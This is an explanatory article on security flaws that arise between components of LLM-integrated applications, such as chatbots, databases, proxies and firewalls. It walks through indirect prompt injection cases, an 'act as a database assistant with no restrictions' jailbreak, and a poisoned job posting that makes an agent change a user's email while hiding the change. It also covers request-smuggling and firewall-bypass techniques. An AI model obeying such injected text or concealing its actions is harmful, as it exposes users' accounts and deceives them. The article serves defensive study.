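# Security Vulnerabilities from Component Interactions in LLM-Integrated Applications

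## The parts of an LLM application and what an interaction flaw is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM-integrated application puts an LLM inside ordinary software, such as a shop's support chat, a mail client that drafts replies or an assistant for programmers. Besides the model, the application has a web page, a server, a collection of documents, one or more databases and a set of tools through which the model's output can change something outside the conversation. Each of these is a component, meaning a part of the application with its own job and rules.

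Security testers know most of these components well individually, but much of what goes wrong in the combined product goes wrong between them. One component passes on data that nobody has checked, and the next acts on it as though somebody had. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of 105 studies, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier surveys for treating the model as the place where an attack ends, when it is often a conduit to something else. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) reach a similar view in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, which examines the classic web attacks class by class. They argue that the model seldom creates the underlying weakness, but carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output.

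### One request through a customer-service assistant

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop, opens the chat window, and asks where an order is and whether there is still time to return it. The shop's software has a common design. Whenever one component passes data to another, it matters who controls the data and what the receiving code assumes without checking.

The browser page sends the question to the server with a session cookie, a short string that the server issued at login and that the browser automatically attaches to later requests to the same site. The customer controls everything in the request, including the question and any values the page fills in, because anyone can write a request by hand without using the page. A careful server therefore assumes only that a valid cookie identifies an account.

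The server passes the question and the account's identity to the orchestration code, the ordinary program that builds prompts, calls the model and acts on its output. The code can reasonably rely on the server to have established who is asking. But it creates a risk if it only writes the customer's name into the prompt, because the identity is then just another line of text rather than a fact that software enforces.

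Next, the orchestration code searches the shop's documents for passages about returns and about the product. The shop wrote the returns policy, a supplier probably wrote the product description, and strangers wrote the reviews, but the code treats all of it as reference material. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately built this weakness into TicketOracle, a laboratory application for studying such attacks. An outsider can store a review of a concert, and the assistant reads that review when somebody else asks about the concert.

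The code then assembles the prompt. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) writes this step as p = α(q, g(f(q))), where q is the customer's query and p is the prompt the model receives. The function f picks out the subject of the query, such as a product name, g looks that subject up in the application's own data, and α combines the result with the query. The customer supplies only q, but anyone who can write to the data that g searches can also influence p. In laboratory tests on a shopping chatbot running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a poisoned database steered the answers. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the customer never sees p and the company that runs the model never sees the original q, so neither can tell what the application changed.

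Because the question concerns a particular order, the model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request that the orchestration code executes. This one specifies an order-lookup function and an order number. The model wrote the call, but everyone whose text went into the prompt had some influence on it. The orchestration code treats the call as a request for something the customer wants and is entitled to. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a consultancy's guide to planning security tests, describes the model as a two-way trust boundary because both its input and its output may be hostile.

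The orchestration code turns the call into a database query and sends it over a connection using the shop's own credentials. The database relies on the calling code to have checked whether this customer may see this row. It can hardly check this itself, because every query arrives with those same credentials.

When the record comes back, the orchestration code adds it to the prompt so that the model can write an answer. Some fields hold text that outsiders typed, such as a delivery note, and others should never reach a customer. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical shop whose API (application programming interface, the set of requests that other software can make of it) returns session identifiers and internal customer numbers along with each order. The web page never displays those fields, but the assistant receives them all, so an attacker can get them just by asking it for the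 order's technical details. Such an API is built on the assumption that its caller will discard the extra fields.

Finally, the server sends the model's answer to the browser. The page is built on the assumption that the answer contains only text to display and no code to run.

In security engineering, a source is a point where attacker-controlled data enters. Here the sources are the chat box, the review and the delivery note. A sink is an operation that does harm if such data reaches it unchecked. The database query and the display of the answer are both sinks, and an assistant with more powers might add refunds or password resets. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that warrant different levels of trust. Nearly every hand-over in the shop crosses one.

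### Instructions and data in one stream

Software splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in the tokens as a single sequence and computes which token is likely to come next. The shop's instructions, the customer's question, the order record and the stranger's review are all part of that sequence rather than separate inputs.

A programmer can send a database a command with placeholders and supply the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as part of the command. Models have no equivalent way to separate commands from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

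Developers label the parts using the model's chat template, a format that the model's makers fix during training. The template surrounds each stretch of text with special tokens that mark it as system, user or tool text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. But these markers are part of the same input sequence as the text they label, and the model learns from examples how to treat them.

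*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether role labels keep text from different roles separate inside a model. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels to measure which role the model attributed to a text. The reading for injected text stayed close to the baseline, whereas it would have fallen to zero if the labels had kept roles separate. Across four model architectures and at every layer, the style of a text determined which role the model attributed to it. Probes measure how a model represents text, which is not quite the same as what the model does next, but a label whose influence fades inside the model is still a poor basis for a security check.

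This makes prompt injection possible, which is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the review in the imaginary shop. The user whose request triggers an indirect attack is usually innocent. The Record, a security news site, describes how a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it, and the system could follow that instruction instead of assessing the CV. Singh and colleagues consider indirect injection the greater danger because the hostile text can come from any outside material the application takes in.

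Defenders try to detect injection attempts, train models to prioritize genuine instructions, and mark which text is data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, objects that all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone. The choice of model still matters, since Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that their attacks succeeded far more often against some of their seven models than against others.

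### Terms from web security

The rest of an LLM application is an ordinary web application, with the usual defences and weaknesses. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site (strictly, one combination of protocol, host name and port) from reading another site's data. A site can add a content security policy, an allow-list of the sources from which a page may load scripts, images and other resources. The browser blocks any source not on the list.

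Cross-site scripting (XSS) bypasses the same-origin policy by getting an attacker's script into a page that a trusted site serves. This happens when the site inserts outside text into the page without encoding it as plain text. The browser then runs the script with all the site's privileges. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the session cookie. A hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The browser attaches the cookie, and the site makes a change the victim did not ask for.

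In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker cannot reach directly, typically on an internal network. Deserialization rebuilds objects that a program has converted into a string of bytes to save or send them. It is unsafe when an attacker supplies the bytes, because the program may then create objects or run code of the attacker's choosing.

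The simplest of these weaknesses is a missing ownership check, usually called an "insecure direct object reference" (IDOR) in security papers. The application returns any record named in a request without checking whether the requester is allowed to see it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in a real customer chatbot. Its order numbers followed a predictable pattern and its lookup function did not check who owned an order, so anyone could enter other order numbers and get strangers' email addresses and shipping details. Comparing the order's owner with a logged-in account would have prevented this.

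### What makes a flaw an interaction flaw

An interaction flaw is a vulnerability that exists because one component wrongly relies on another for a safety check. It occurs on a path from a source to a sink, where the operation at the sink is safe only if some condition holds, for instance that the account in a request belongs to the person asking. Each component on the path relies on another to have tested that condition, and none of them tests it. Removing the path, or testing the condition at a point on the path that the data must pass through, eliminates the flaw. A file parser crashing on a malformed file is not an interaction flaw, since anyone testing the parser alone could find the fault.

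Include Security describes a hypothetical support chatbot that shows the pattern with very few parts. The chatbot can call an account-management API whose only function resets the secret key for a user's account. The API has no access controls of its own and, as designed, resets the key of whichever account the request names. The orchestration code also works as designed, executing the model's tool calls and reporting the results. The rule that users may reset only their own keys appears only in a sentence in the prompt.

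Eve, logged in as herself, asks for a reset of Bob's key, and the model refuses. She tries again, claiming that Bob asked for it. The model treats the request as Bob's, the API resets the key, and the chatbot shows Eve the new one.

Testing the two components separately would not reveal the flaw. The API resets the accounts that its caller names, and the orchestration code relays calls unchanged. Neither component checks that the account in the request matches the logged-in account, and neither specification mentions such a check. In Include Security's repaired version, the model can choose only the action, and the user's credential is sent in a part of the request that the model cannot write.

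The model is partly at fault, since it had the rule and misapplied it, but a better model would only make the exploit rarer. The API would still reset any account on request, so a more persuasive message or a second tool connected to the same API would make accounts vulnerable again.

Whether the API was insecure from the start depends on its history. If its only caller used to be a server that compared the accounts first, the arrangement was secure until somebody connected a chatbot. Connecting the chatbot made it insecure without requiring any change to the API's code.

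### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about such a change at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

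Nothing in this story malfunctions. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. Building a list of sensitive files into the compiler is impractical, because somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever the list grew. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when the operators granted the extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources. It held the user's permission to write the user's files and its own permission to write the statistics, and it had no way to specify which permission a given write should use.

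A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Include Security's chatbot fits this description because it has access to every account's key and works for whichever customer is typing. Indirect injection makes the problem worse than it was for the compiler, because the author of a poisoned review can influence what the deputy does without even being a user in that conversation.

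Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write to that file without using its permission over its own directory. The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" distinguishes the model from the compiler, which could keep its two authorities apart once the system gave it the means. A model cannot do so dependably, because it takes in everything as one sequence of tokens. The Record concludes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, but it is too sweeping for the application, since keeping the user's credential out of the model's reach is a traditional fix made in the code around the model.

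### Secure parts, insecure wholes

Hardy's evidence was an anecdote, but in the same years theorists were proving that combining components that each meet a mathematical definition of security can produce a system that does not. They were concerned with military systems that hold secret and unclassified information side by side. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains the definitions. Noninterference requires that secret inputs have no effect on the outputs that an unclassified user sees. Deducibility security, a related property for systems whose behaviour can vary from run to run, requires that nothing the unclassified user observes rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. Connecting two systems that both have deducibility security can produce one that lacks it.

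Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote that report, had found the first failure of this kind. Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) credits a 1987 paper by McCullough with showing that generalized noninterference, another extension of the original idea to systems of variable behaviour, may not hold when one system is connected to another. McCullough returned to the subject in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), and also proposed restrictiveness, a stricter property that was the first to hold under arbitrary connections.

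*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a device that takes two secret inputs, H1 and H2, and combines them with a random string R using XOR (⊕), an operation in which any string combined with itself cancels out. The device's public output is L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R, and it delivers R on a separate secret output. Because R is random and independent of the inputs, L on its own reveals nothing about either of them, and the device is provably secure. But if a wire connects the secret output to the second secret input, then H2 = R and the public output becomes L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1, which exposes the first secret input. The wire breaks no rule, since it joins one secret connection to another, but it violates the proof's assumption that the inputs are independent of R.

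According to the chapter, most low-level composition problems arise from some sort of feedback. LLM applications have a lot of feedback, since the result of each tool call goes back into the prompt and shapes the next call. The theorems concern leaks of secrets from idealised machines and don't prove anything about any particular chatbot. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that the condition enforced by practical checking tools such as Jif and JSFlow can also fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, from a research network on the science of security, lists web browsers among the places where real attacks have exploited interactions between components.

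## Earlier web exploits in which two components read the same data differently

Websites had serious interaction flaws long before anyone connected them to language models. Some of the worst arose because two programs read the same bytes differently. LLM applications have the same problem because they use the same proxies and server software as other websites.

### HTTP request smuggling

A browser's request to a large website usually passes through at least two servers. The front end, or proxy, receives requests and forwards them to a back end, which runs the application. Opening a new connection for each request would be slow, so the front end sends many users' requests over a single connection, back to back with no separator. The back end has to use each request's headers, the lines at the top that describe it, to work out where the request ends.

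In HTTP request smuggling, an attacker sends a request whose length the front-end and back-end servers calculate differently. James Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks* (2019) gives a small example, a request with the body `12345G` and two headers for the body's length, the first giving 6 bytes and the second 5. The front end uses the first header and forwards all six bytes. The back end uses the second, so it reads five bytes, responds, and leaves the G on the connection. When another user's POST request arrives, the back end reads the command as GPOST, which doesn't exist, and the user gets an error. An attacker who leaves a longer fragment can do much more harm, because the back end treats the fragment as the beginning of the other user's request.

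Many servers reject a request with two stated lengths, so practical attacks mostly rely on chunked encoding, HTTP's other way of marking the end of a body. The sender divides the body into chunks, puts each chunk's size in front of it, and finishes with a chunk of size zero. PortSwigger's tutorial *HTTP request smuggling* gives an example of a request that uses both methods. Its header states the body's full length of 13 bytes, made up of a zero (1 byte), two line breaks (2 bytes each) and the word SMUGGLED (8 bytes). A front end that uses the stated length forwards the whole body, but a back end that reads chunks stops after the first 5 bytes, which form the zero-size chunk, and treats the other 8 as the start of the next request.

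The HTTP standard requires servers to ignore the stated length when a message also uses chunks, so two servers that followed it would read the message the same way. But some servers don't support chunks in requests, and others don't recognize the header that announces them if it contains a stray space or tab. Kettle points out that such a quirk is harmless when both servers have it. Testing either server alone would reveal, at most, a small departure from the standard.

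The company Watchfire documented request smuggling in 2005, but the technique had a reputation for being difficult, and most researchers ignored it until Kettle's paper. Kettle tested it on companies that pay bounties for reported vulnerabilities. On Trello, a smuggled fragment turned the next user's request into an edit of Kettle's own profile, which then displayed the request, including the user's login cookies. New Relic's internal systems relied on the front end to add headers identifying the account behind each request. A smuggled request bypassed this step, so Kettle supplied the headers and gained administrator access to an internal API. Kettle also compromised PayPal's login page and earned more than $70,000 in bounties in total.

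In the follow-up, *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (2025), Kettle argues that six years of repairs have mostly hidden the problem. Firewalls now block the malformed headers that testers used to send, so the usual tests miss sites that are still vulnerable. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, was examining a site behind Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for much of the web, when the test attack caught visitors who were trying to reach other sites, including banks. The components that read requests differently were inside Cloudflare's own network, which exposed more than 24 million websites. Cloudflare patched the flaw within hours. Akamai, which runs a similar network, took 65 days to fully resolve a flaw that had let researchers choose what visitors to a LastPass login site saw. All of these tests were authorised.

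Until recently, researchers generally dismissed as unexploitable the case where the front end misses the Content-Length header but the back end reads it. The back end waits for a body that the front end never sends, and the front end waits for a response, until one of them times out. Kettle avoided this deadlock on a Microsoft web server by requesting a file name that Windows reserves for hardware devices, a detail that someone reviewing the proxy would be unlikely to consider. The server responded immediately, kept the connection open, and treated the first bytes of the next request as the missing body.

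Kettle recommends that front ends and back ends stop using HTTP/1.1 to communicate with each other. Its successor, HTTP/2, gives the length of each message in a single, unambiguous way. Many front ends already accept HTTP/2 from browsers but translate it into HTTP/1.1 for the back end. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it introduces another length that the two ends can interpret differently. Defenders of HTTP/1.1 reply that its software is older and has had more testing. Kettle grants that HTTP/2 is more complex and will have bugs, but expects far fewer of them to be exploitable.

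That argument seems right, but not everyone can act on it. When Kettle wrote, the widely used server nginx and several large networks, including Akamai, couldn't yet send HTTP/2 to a back end. When Amazon was told of a parsing discrepancy involving its load balancer, it declined to change the default because some very old clients send malformed requests. For sites that must keep HTTP/1.1, PortSwigger recommends that the front end rewrite ambiguous requests into a standard form and that the back end reject any that remain ambiguous. Either measure would have stopped the 13-byte example.

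### React2Shell

React is a JavaScript library for building the interactive parts of web pages. Its Server Components feature runs some of a page's code on the server and sends the result to the browser. In December 2025, React's developers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-55182) that let anyone run programs on such a server by sending it one request, without logging in. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, and Sylvie Mayer, who helped, called it React2Shell.

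The browser and the server exchange data in a format called Flight, which Pawar examines in detail in *Weaponizing And Defending The React Flight Protocol*. The server sends descriptions of page elements, instructions about which code to load, and placeholders for results that aren't ready yet. The browser sends form contents and other arguments for server functions, which code in the browser may call.

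A request in Flight consists of numbered chunks that can refer to one another. A reference may include a path, which is a list of property names for the server to look up in order. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, a conference talk by maple3142 and Ginoah, gives a harmless example. Field b in chunk 0 refers to chunk 1 with the path "foo", "bar". Chunk 1 contains a "foo" that contains a "bar" equal to 763, so the server sets b to 763.

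However, JavaScript objects also inherit properties from built-in objects, in addition to those the sender puts in them. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks for it among the inherited ones. One inherited property leads to the function that creates objects of that type, and one more step leads to Function, a built-in function that turns text into runnable code. React's decoder followed each path name by name without checking whether the object itself had the property or inherited it. A path could therefore start in the attacker's form data and end at Function.

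The patch adds that check at every step. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* describes a related mistake, in which the decoder did check for ownership but used the object's own copy of the checking function. An attacker who supplied the object could supply that function too. The repaired code uses a trusted copy.

After reaching Function, an attacker still needed something to call it. Mayer recalls on sylvie.fyi that the pair could soon build a malicious function but had no way to run it, and that Davidson spent well over a hundred hours before succeeding. The solution was to forge one of React's internal records. Flight lets a request refer to React's record of a chunk instead of the chunk's contents. JavaScript code that waits for a result will also call a method named "then" on any object that has one. Together, these features made React process a forged record as genuine. React's code for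 retrieving uploaded files then took a piece of text from the record and passed it to a lookup function that the record also supplied. In the forged record, the text was the attacker's program and the lookup function was Function. The waiting code then ran the resulting function.

Apart from the missing check, every feature in this sequence worked as designed. Pawar compares Flight with the older deserialization formats of Java, Python and PHP, which have repeatedly let attackers run code. JSON, the plain text format underneath Flight, doesn't have this problem because decoding it produces only data. Flight adds references, paths and objects with behaviour, which give the sender of a request some control over which of React's functions run. Pawar calls it a design mistake to let a network request specify property paths at all, and thinks the patch treats a symptom because the decoder still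 follows them. That argument is persuasive, but Pawar's top recommendation, validating the input at the start of every server function, wouldn't have stopped React2Shell because the attack ran before any such function did.

The same ordering explains why default applications were vulnerable. According to Trend Micro, React decoded the request before checking whether the server function named in it existed. Login checks inside the application ran even later. React's advisory (2025) warned that an application with no server functions of its own could still be vulnerable if it supported Server Components, and Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported that the attack worked reliably in default configurations. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, includes its own copy of the React code instead of listing React as a dependency, which caused many tools that scan for outdated dependencies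 to miss it.

React2Shell is a borderline interaction flaw. All the faulty code was in the decoder, and a tester could have found it by examining the decoder alone. However, the decoder was safe only if paths led to fields that the sender had included. React's own browser code presumably writes only such paths, but an attacker doesn't have to use that code.

React gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Davidson reported it on 29 November, and the fix and the announcement came out together on 3 December. Fake exploits circulated almost at once, and scanners based on them wrongly declared some sites safe. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a genuine exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that on 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities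 used in real attacks.

Trend Micro saw exploitation attempts surge between 5 and 8 December and counted nearly 145 published exploits of varying quality. Criminals used the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, botnet software and remote-control tools. One malicious script downloaded legitimate security scanners and used them to search the compromised server for passwords and cloud credentials. Pawar reports that the security company Sysdig linked some of the attacks to North Korean state hackers.

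### How requests got past the firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach an application and blocks those that resemble known attacks. Meta, which created React, and Vercel, which develops Next.js, briefed the main hosting and firewall companies before the announcement, so blocking rules were ready that day.

Cloudflare's firewall looked for a string that the exploit needed, and Mayer and Davidson, who had found the flaw, spent about ten hours trying and failing to write an exploit without it. Mayer then remembered that many firewalls inspect only the first part of a request, up to a set number of bytes. Next.js accepts requests of up to 1 MB by default. With about 500 KB of filler before the string, the request passed Cloudflare's firewall and the exploit ran. Refusing any request too long to inspect in full would have prevented this, but it would also have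 blocked some legitimate requests.

Mayer gives 128 KB as the inspection limit on Cloudflare's free tier, but Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) says that this was the limit for Enterprise customers and that other plans had lower ones. On 5 December the company began raising the limit to 1 MB to match Next.js. Its internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off, and that change triggered an old bug. According to Cloudflare's account of the outage (2025), sites accounting for 28% of its web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

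Cloudflare lowered the new limit on paid plans because inspecting more of each request made the firewall block too many legitimate ones, according to its *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025). It put the limit back to 128 KB for Enterprise customers and set it at 8 KB for Professional and Business customers, who could ask for the full 1 MB. Free customers kept the 1 MB limit because they hadn't seen the same increase in false alarms. With the default limits on paid plans, the firewall could still read less of a request than the application did.

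Vercel, which also hosts websites, offered $50,000 for each distinct way around its firewall. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers took part and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. Mayer counts 23 techniques, but $1 million at $50,000 each matches 20.

The security company Hacktron, whose team earned $170,000 from the contest, describes five bypasses, most of which exploited differences in how the firewall and the application read a web form. The form declares a boundary, a string that separates its fields, and the firewall ignored any text outside the boundaries. When Hacktron's researchers declared two boundaries, the firewall used one and found no fields to inspect, while the application used the other and read the whole attack. Another bypass hid the forbidden string in a text encoding that the application understood but the firewall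 didn't convert. In a third, a malformed header made the firewall's parser fail, so the firewall forwarded the request unchecked. The firewall would have stopped this attack if it had blocked requests it couldn't parse.

Vercel fixed these bypasses as they were reported, and Hacktron found further disagreements in the repaired version. It appeared to Hacktron, from the outside, that Vercel eventually stopped interpreting the form and had the firewall search the entire body for forbidden strings. This removed the disagreement over boundaries and fields, but it was likely to be slower and to block more legitimate requests.

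Davidson and Mayer exploited the fact that React could decode the same text several times. They encoded the text one more time than the firewall would decode it. Vercel responded by decoding until nothing was left to decode. In other bypasses, the application assembled the forbidden string from pieces after the request had passed the firewall, so the full string never appeared in the request. Better parsing can't stop these bypasses, because the firewall would have to run the request to find out what it does. Filters that screen prompts and links for LLM applications have a similar problem.

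Firewalls had this weakness before React2Shell. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, sent 373,670 automatically generated requests through five well-known firewalls to small test applications written with six web frameworks. They varied only the formatting around the attack text. They confirmed 1,207 bypasses, although their results table lists Amazon's firewall as not bypassed. They also built a proxy that rewrites or rejects requests that depart from the HTTP standards, and it stopped every bypass they found. PortSwigger recommends much the same remedy for request smuggling, and both work because they leave only one way to read the request. The proxy wouldn't help against a correctly formatted request whose attack is assembled later.

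Finding such disagreements takes less skill than it used to. After the contest, Hacktron gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tools for sending test requests to the firewall and a reconstruction of its source code. The model found every bypass the team had found by hand, but it did poorly without the code.

### What the firewalls achieved

The firewalls still stopped many attacks. Vercel's blocked more than 6 million exploit attempts against vulnerable sites in the weeks after the announcement, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* notes that its blocking rules covered free customers as well as paying ones. Most attackers don't discover their own bypasses. The attempts that Rapid7 recorded on its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attacks, used the same technique as the exploit published on 4 December, with different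 malicious commands. A filter that recognises the published exploit stops many of the attackers who copy it and gives site owners time to install the patch.

Amazon's published firewall rules may also have shortened that time a little. Mayer believes they helped other researchers work out the exploit sooner, and says several confirmed this. Davidson nevertheless says the early coordination provided real protection from the moment of the announcement. Attacks followed so quickly that briefing the firewall companies first was clearly the right decision.

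Vercel says with "high confidence" that few attacks got past its firewall. Its evidence comes from a second defence, inside the application, which stops JavaScript from turning text into code while React renders a page and alerts Vercel each time it blocks an attempt. This is better evidence than a count of blocked requests, but it can't cover attacks from before Vercel installed the defence. Mayer found in the first days that the exploit worked once a request had passed Vercel's firewall.

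This defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, because even a disguised request has to reach the same sink, which no longer works. Cloudflare's own hosting service appears to have had this protection from the start, since Mayer found that its version of JavaScript lacked Function and that vulnerable copies of Next.js running there weren't exploitable.

Blocking that one operation does not protect against flaws that use a different one. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another batch of vulnerabilities disclosed in May 2026, including server-side request forgery, cross-site scripting and ways to bypass checks that run before a page loads. Cloudflare again told its customers to update immediately. Vercel had given the same advice in December, writing that "platform protections only buy time".

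## Model output that reaches databases, shells and internal services

A firewall that inspects incoming requests to an LLM application may miss an attack because the text it would need to recognise may not exist yet. An attacker writes an ordinary English sentence, the model turns it into a database query, a command or a web address, and the orchestration code passes that output to a component that acts on it. The attacker can also place the sentence in a stored document that the model reads while helping someone else.

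*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only if the model takes part, through its output or its decisions. Many flaws in LLM software fall outside this definition. In one popular library, for example, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code while the library was loading it, before the model had produced any output. Most of the flaws below do need the model, but they involve sinks, such as databases and shells, that web developers have known how to protect for years. The usual protections cover input that reaches the sink from a web form, whereas model output reaches it by a different path.

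### Generated SQL

Most databases accept commands in a language called SQL. In a classic SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, and part of that text changes what the command does. The standard remedy is a prepared statement, a command with placeholders for the visitor's values.

Chatbots that answer questions about a company's data often use the model to write database queries. LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications, fills in a prompt template with the user's question and a description of the database's tables. The model continues the template by writing an SQL query. LangChain extracts the query from the response, runs it, adds the results to the prompt, and prompts the model again for an answer in plain English. LangChain offers one version of this component that runs a single query per question and another, the SQL agent, that can run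 several.

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested this design in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, using a job-listings site they built for the purpose. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, and its database connection could read and change everything. With LangChain's default prompt, anyone could copy or delete the whole table of users just by asking. Both attacks worked in all 20 attempts.

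The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt. Telling the chatbot to ignore them and delete the table failed, but telling it to act as a database assistant with no restrictions worked every time. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate message containing a forged record, in the template's format, that shows the chatbot already running the forbidden command. Models tend to continue in line with the preceding text, so the model writes the command itself and LangChain runs it.

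Another restriction was a prompt instruction to return only the logged-in user's records, and the application filled in that user's ID. The attacker claimed to be user 2 and received user 2's email address. In Include Security's hypothetical example, Eve got Bob's key in much the same way, because that rule also existed only in the prompt.

Attackers could also manipulate the model indirectly by putting instructions in job postings. A posting that told the model to report that there were no jobs always worked on the single-query chatbot and 60% of the time on the SQL agent. Another posting made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, then run a second query to answer the original question so that the person asking saw nothing odd. The attacker could then take over the account through password recovery.

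Pedro and colleagues reproduced these attacks on GPT-4 and several other models of that period, although two models completed the email attack only partly, changing the address but then mentioning it in the answer or getting stuck repeating the change. The success rates are out of date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in April 2026 without success, though they did not refine the prompts. The improvement is only in how models handle such prompts, so a database connection that can delete every table is as dangerous as it was.

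The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, installed locally to avoid harming anyone. The analysts had up to three hours per application and found at least one working attack on each. The most effective defences were limits in ordinary code. One application, Dataherald, rejected any query that would change data, so the analysts could only make it give false answers. Another ran exactly one query per question, which prevented the two-step email attack.

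These were laboratory tests, and Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way remain rare. They suggest that limited disclosure may partly explain this, and cite three catalogued vulnerabilities in frameworks that ran model-written queries with little filtering.

### Limiting what a generated query can do

A prepared statement protects a command's structure from the values inserted into it. When the model writes the whole query, the attacker has already influenced that structure, and there may be no separate values to insert. A query for every customer's address is well-formed SQL. Pedro and colleagues considered traditional SQL sanitization tools but rejected them because they would not flag such a query.

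They first recommend that developers stop letting the model write SQL. Programmers can write the queries themselves and have the model choose one and supply the values, in which case prepared statements work as usual. However, the chatbot can then no longer answer questions that nobody anticipated, and answering those is often the reason for connecting a model to the database. Applications that need to answer such questions have to restrict the query after the model has written it.

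A read-only role is a database account that can read certain tables but cannot change any data. The database enforces this limit regardless of the prompt, so it would have stopped the chatbot from deleting the users table or changing the email address. It would not have kept user 2's address private, because the chatbot needs permission to read that table.

Checking queries reliably in the application is difficult. Neuron, a framework for AI agents, had a tool for read-only queries that checked whether the first word was SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, and then searched for forbidden words. But in MySQL, SELECT can also write its results to a file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025) explains that the list of forbidden words did not cover this option, so an attacker who could influence the model might write files to the database server. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025),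 the database account also needed permission to write files, and the server had to allow writing somewhere useful, such as a folder that the website serves to visitors. Neuron version 2.8.12 fixed the flaw.

A parser that analyzes the query's full structure can reject every construct the developer has not approved, including ones the developer doesn't know about. An account without the file permission would also have stopped this attack. The two protections fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use both.

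Neither of them determines whose records the user may see. Pedro and colleagues handled this by rewriting queries before they ran. If user 5 asks for email addresses, their code replaces the users table in the query with a smaller one that contains only user 5's record. Even a query for every address then returns only user 5's. The rewriting took under 2 milliseconds on average. The protection fails if the ID is wrong, so the ID has to come from the login session rather than from the model, which can misidentify the user.

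The poisoned job posting gets past all of these measures because the user is entitled to read job postings and the query that retrieves them is harmless. For this case, the researchers had a second model inspect query results before the chatbot received them. It flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But many of the 1,120 were machine-written variations on the analysts' prompts, and the researchers warn that attackers could target the second model.

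### Generated code and templates

Some applications run the model's output as a program, for instance to do arithmetic or analyse a spreadsheet. This was a common source of serious flaws in early LLM frameworks. Tong Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that searches a framework's source code for paths from a user's text, through the model, to functions that run code. It also uses prompts to exploit those paths. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise the results published in 2024 as 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, with 11 of the vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports earlier results from tests of 51 applications. The researchers found 17 exploitable, including 16 that let an attacker run code on the server.

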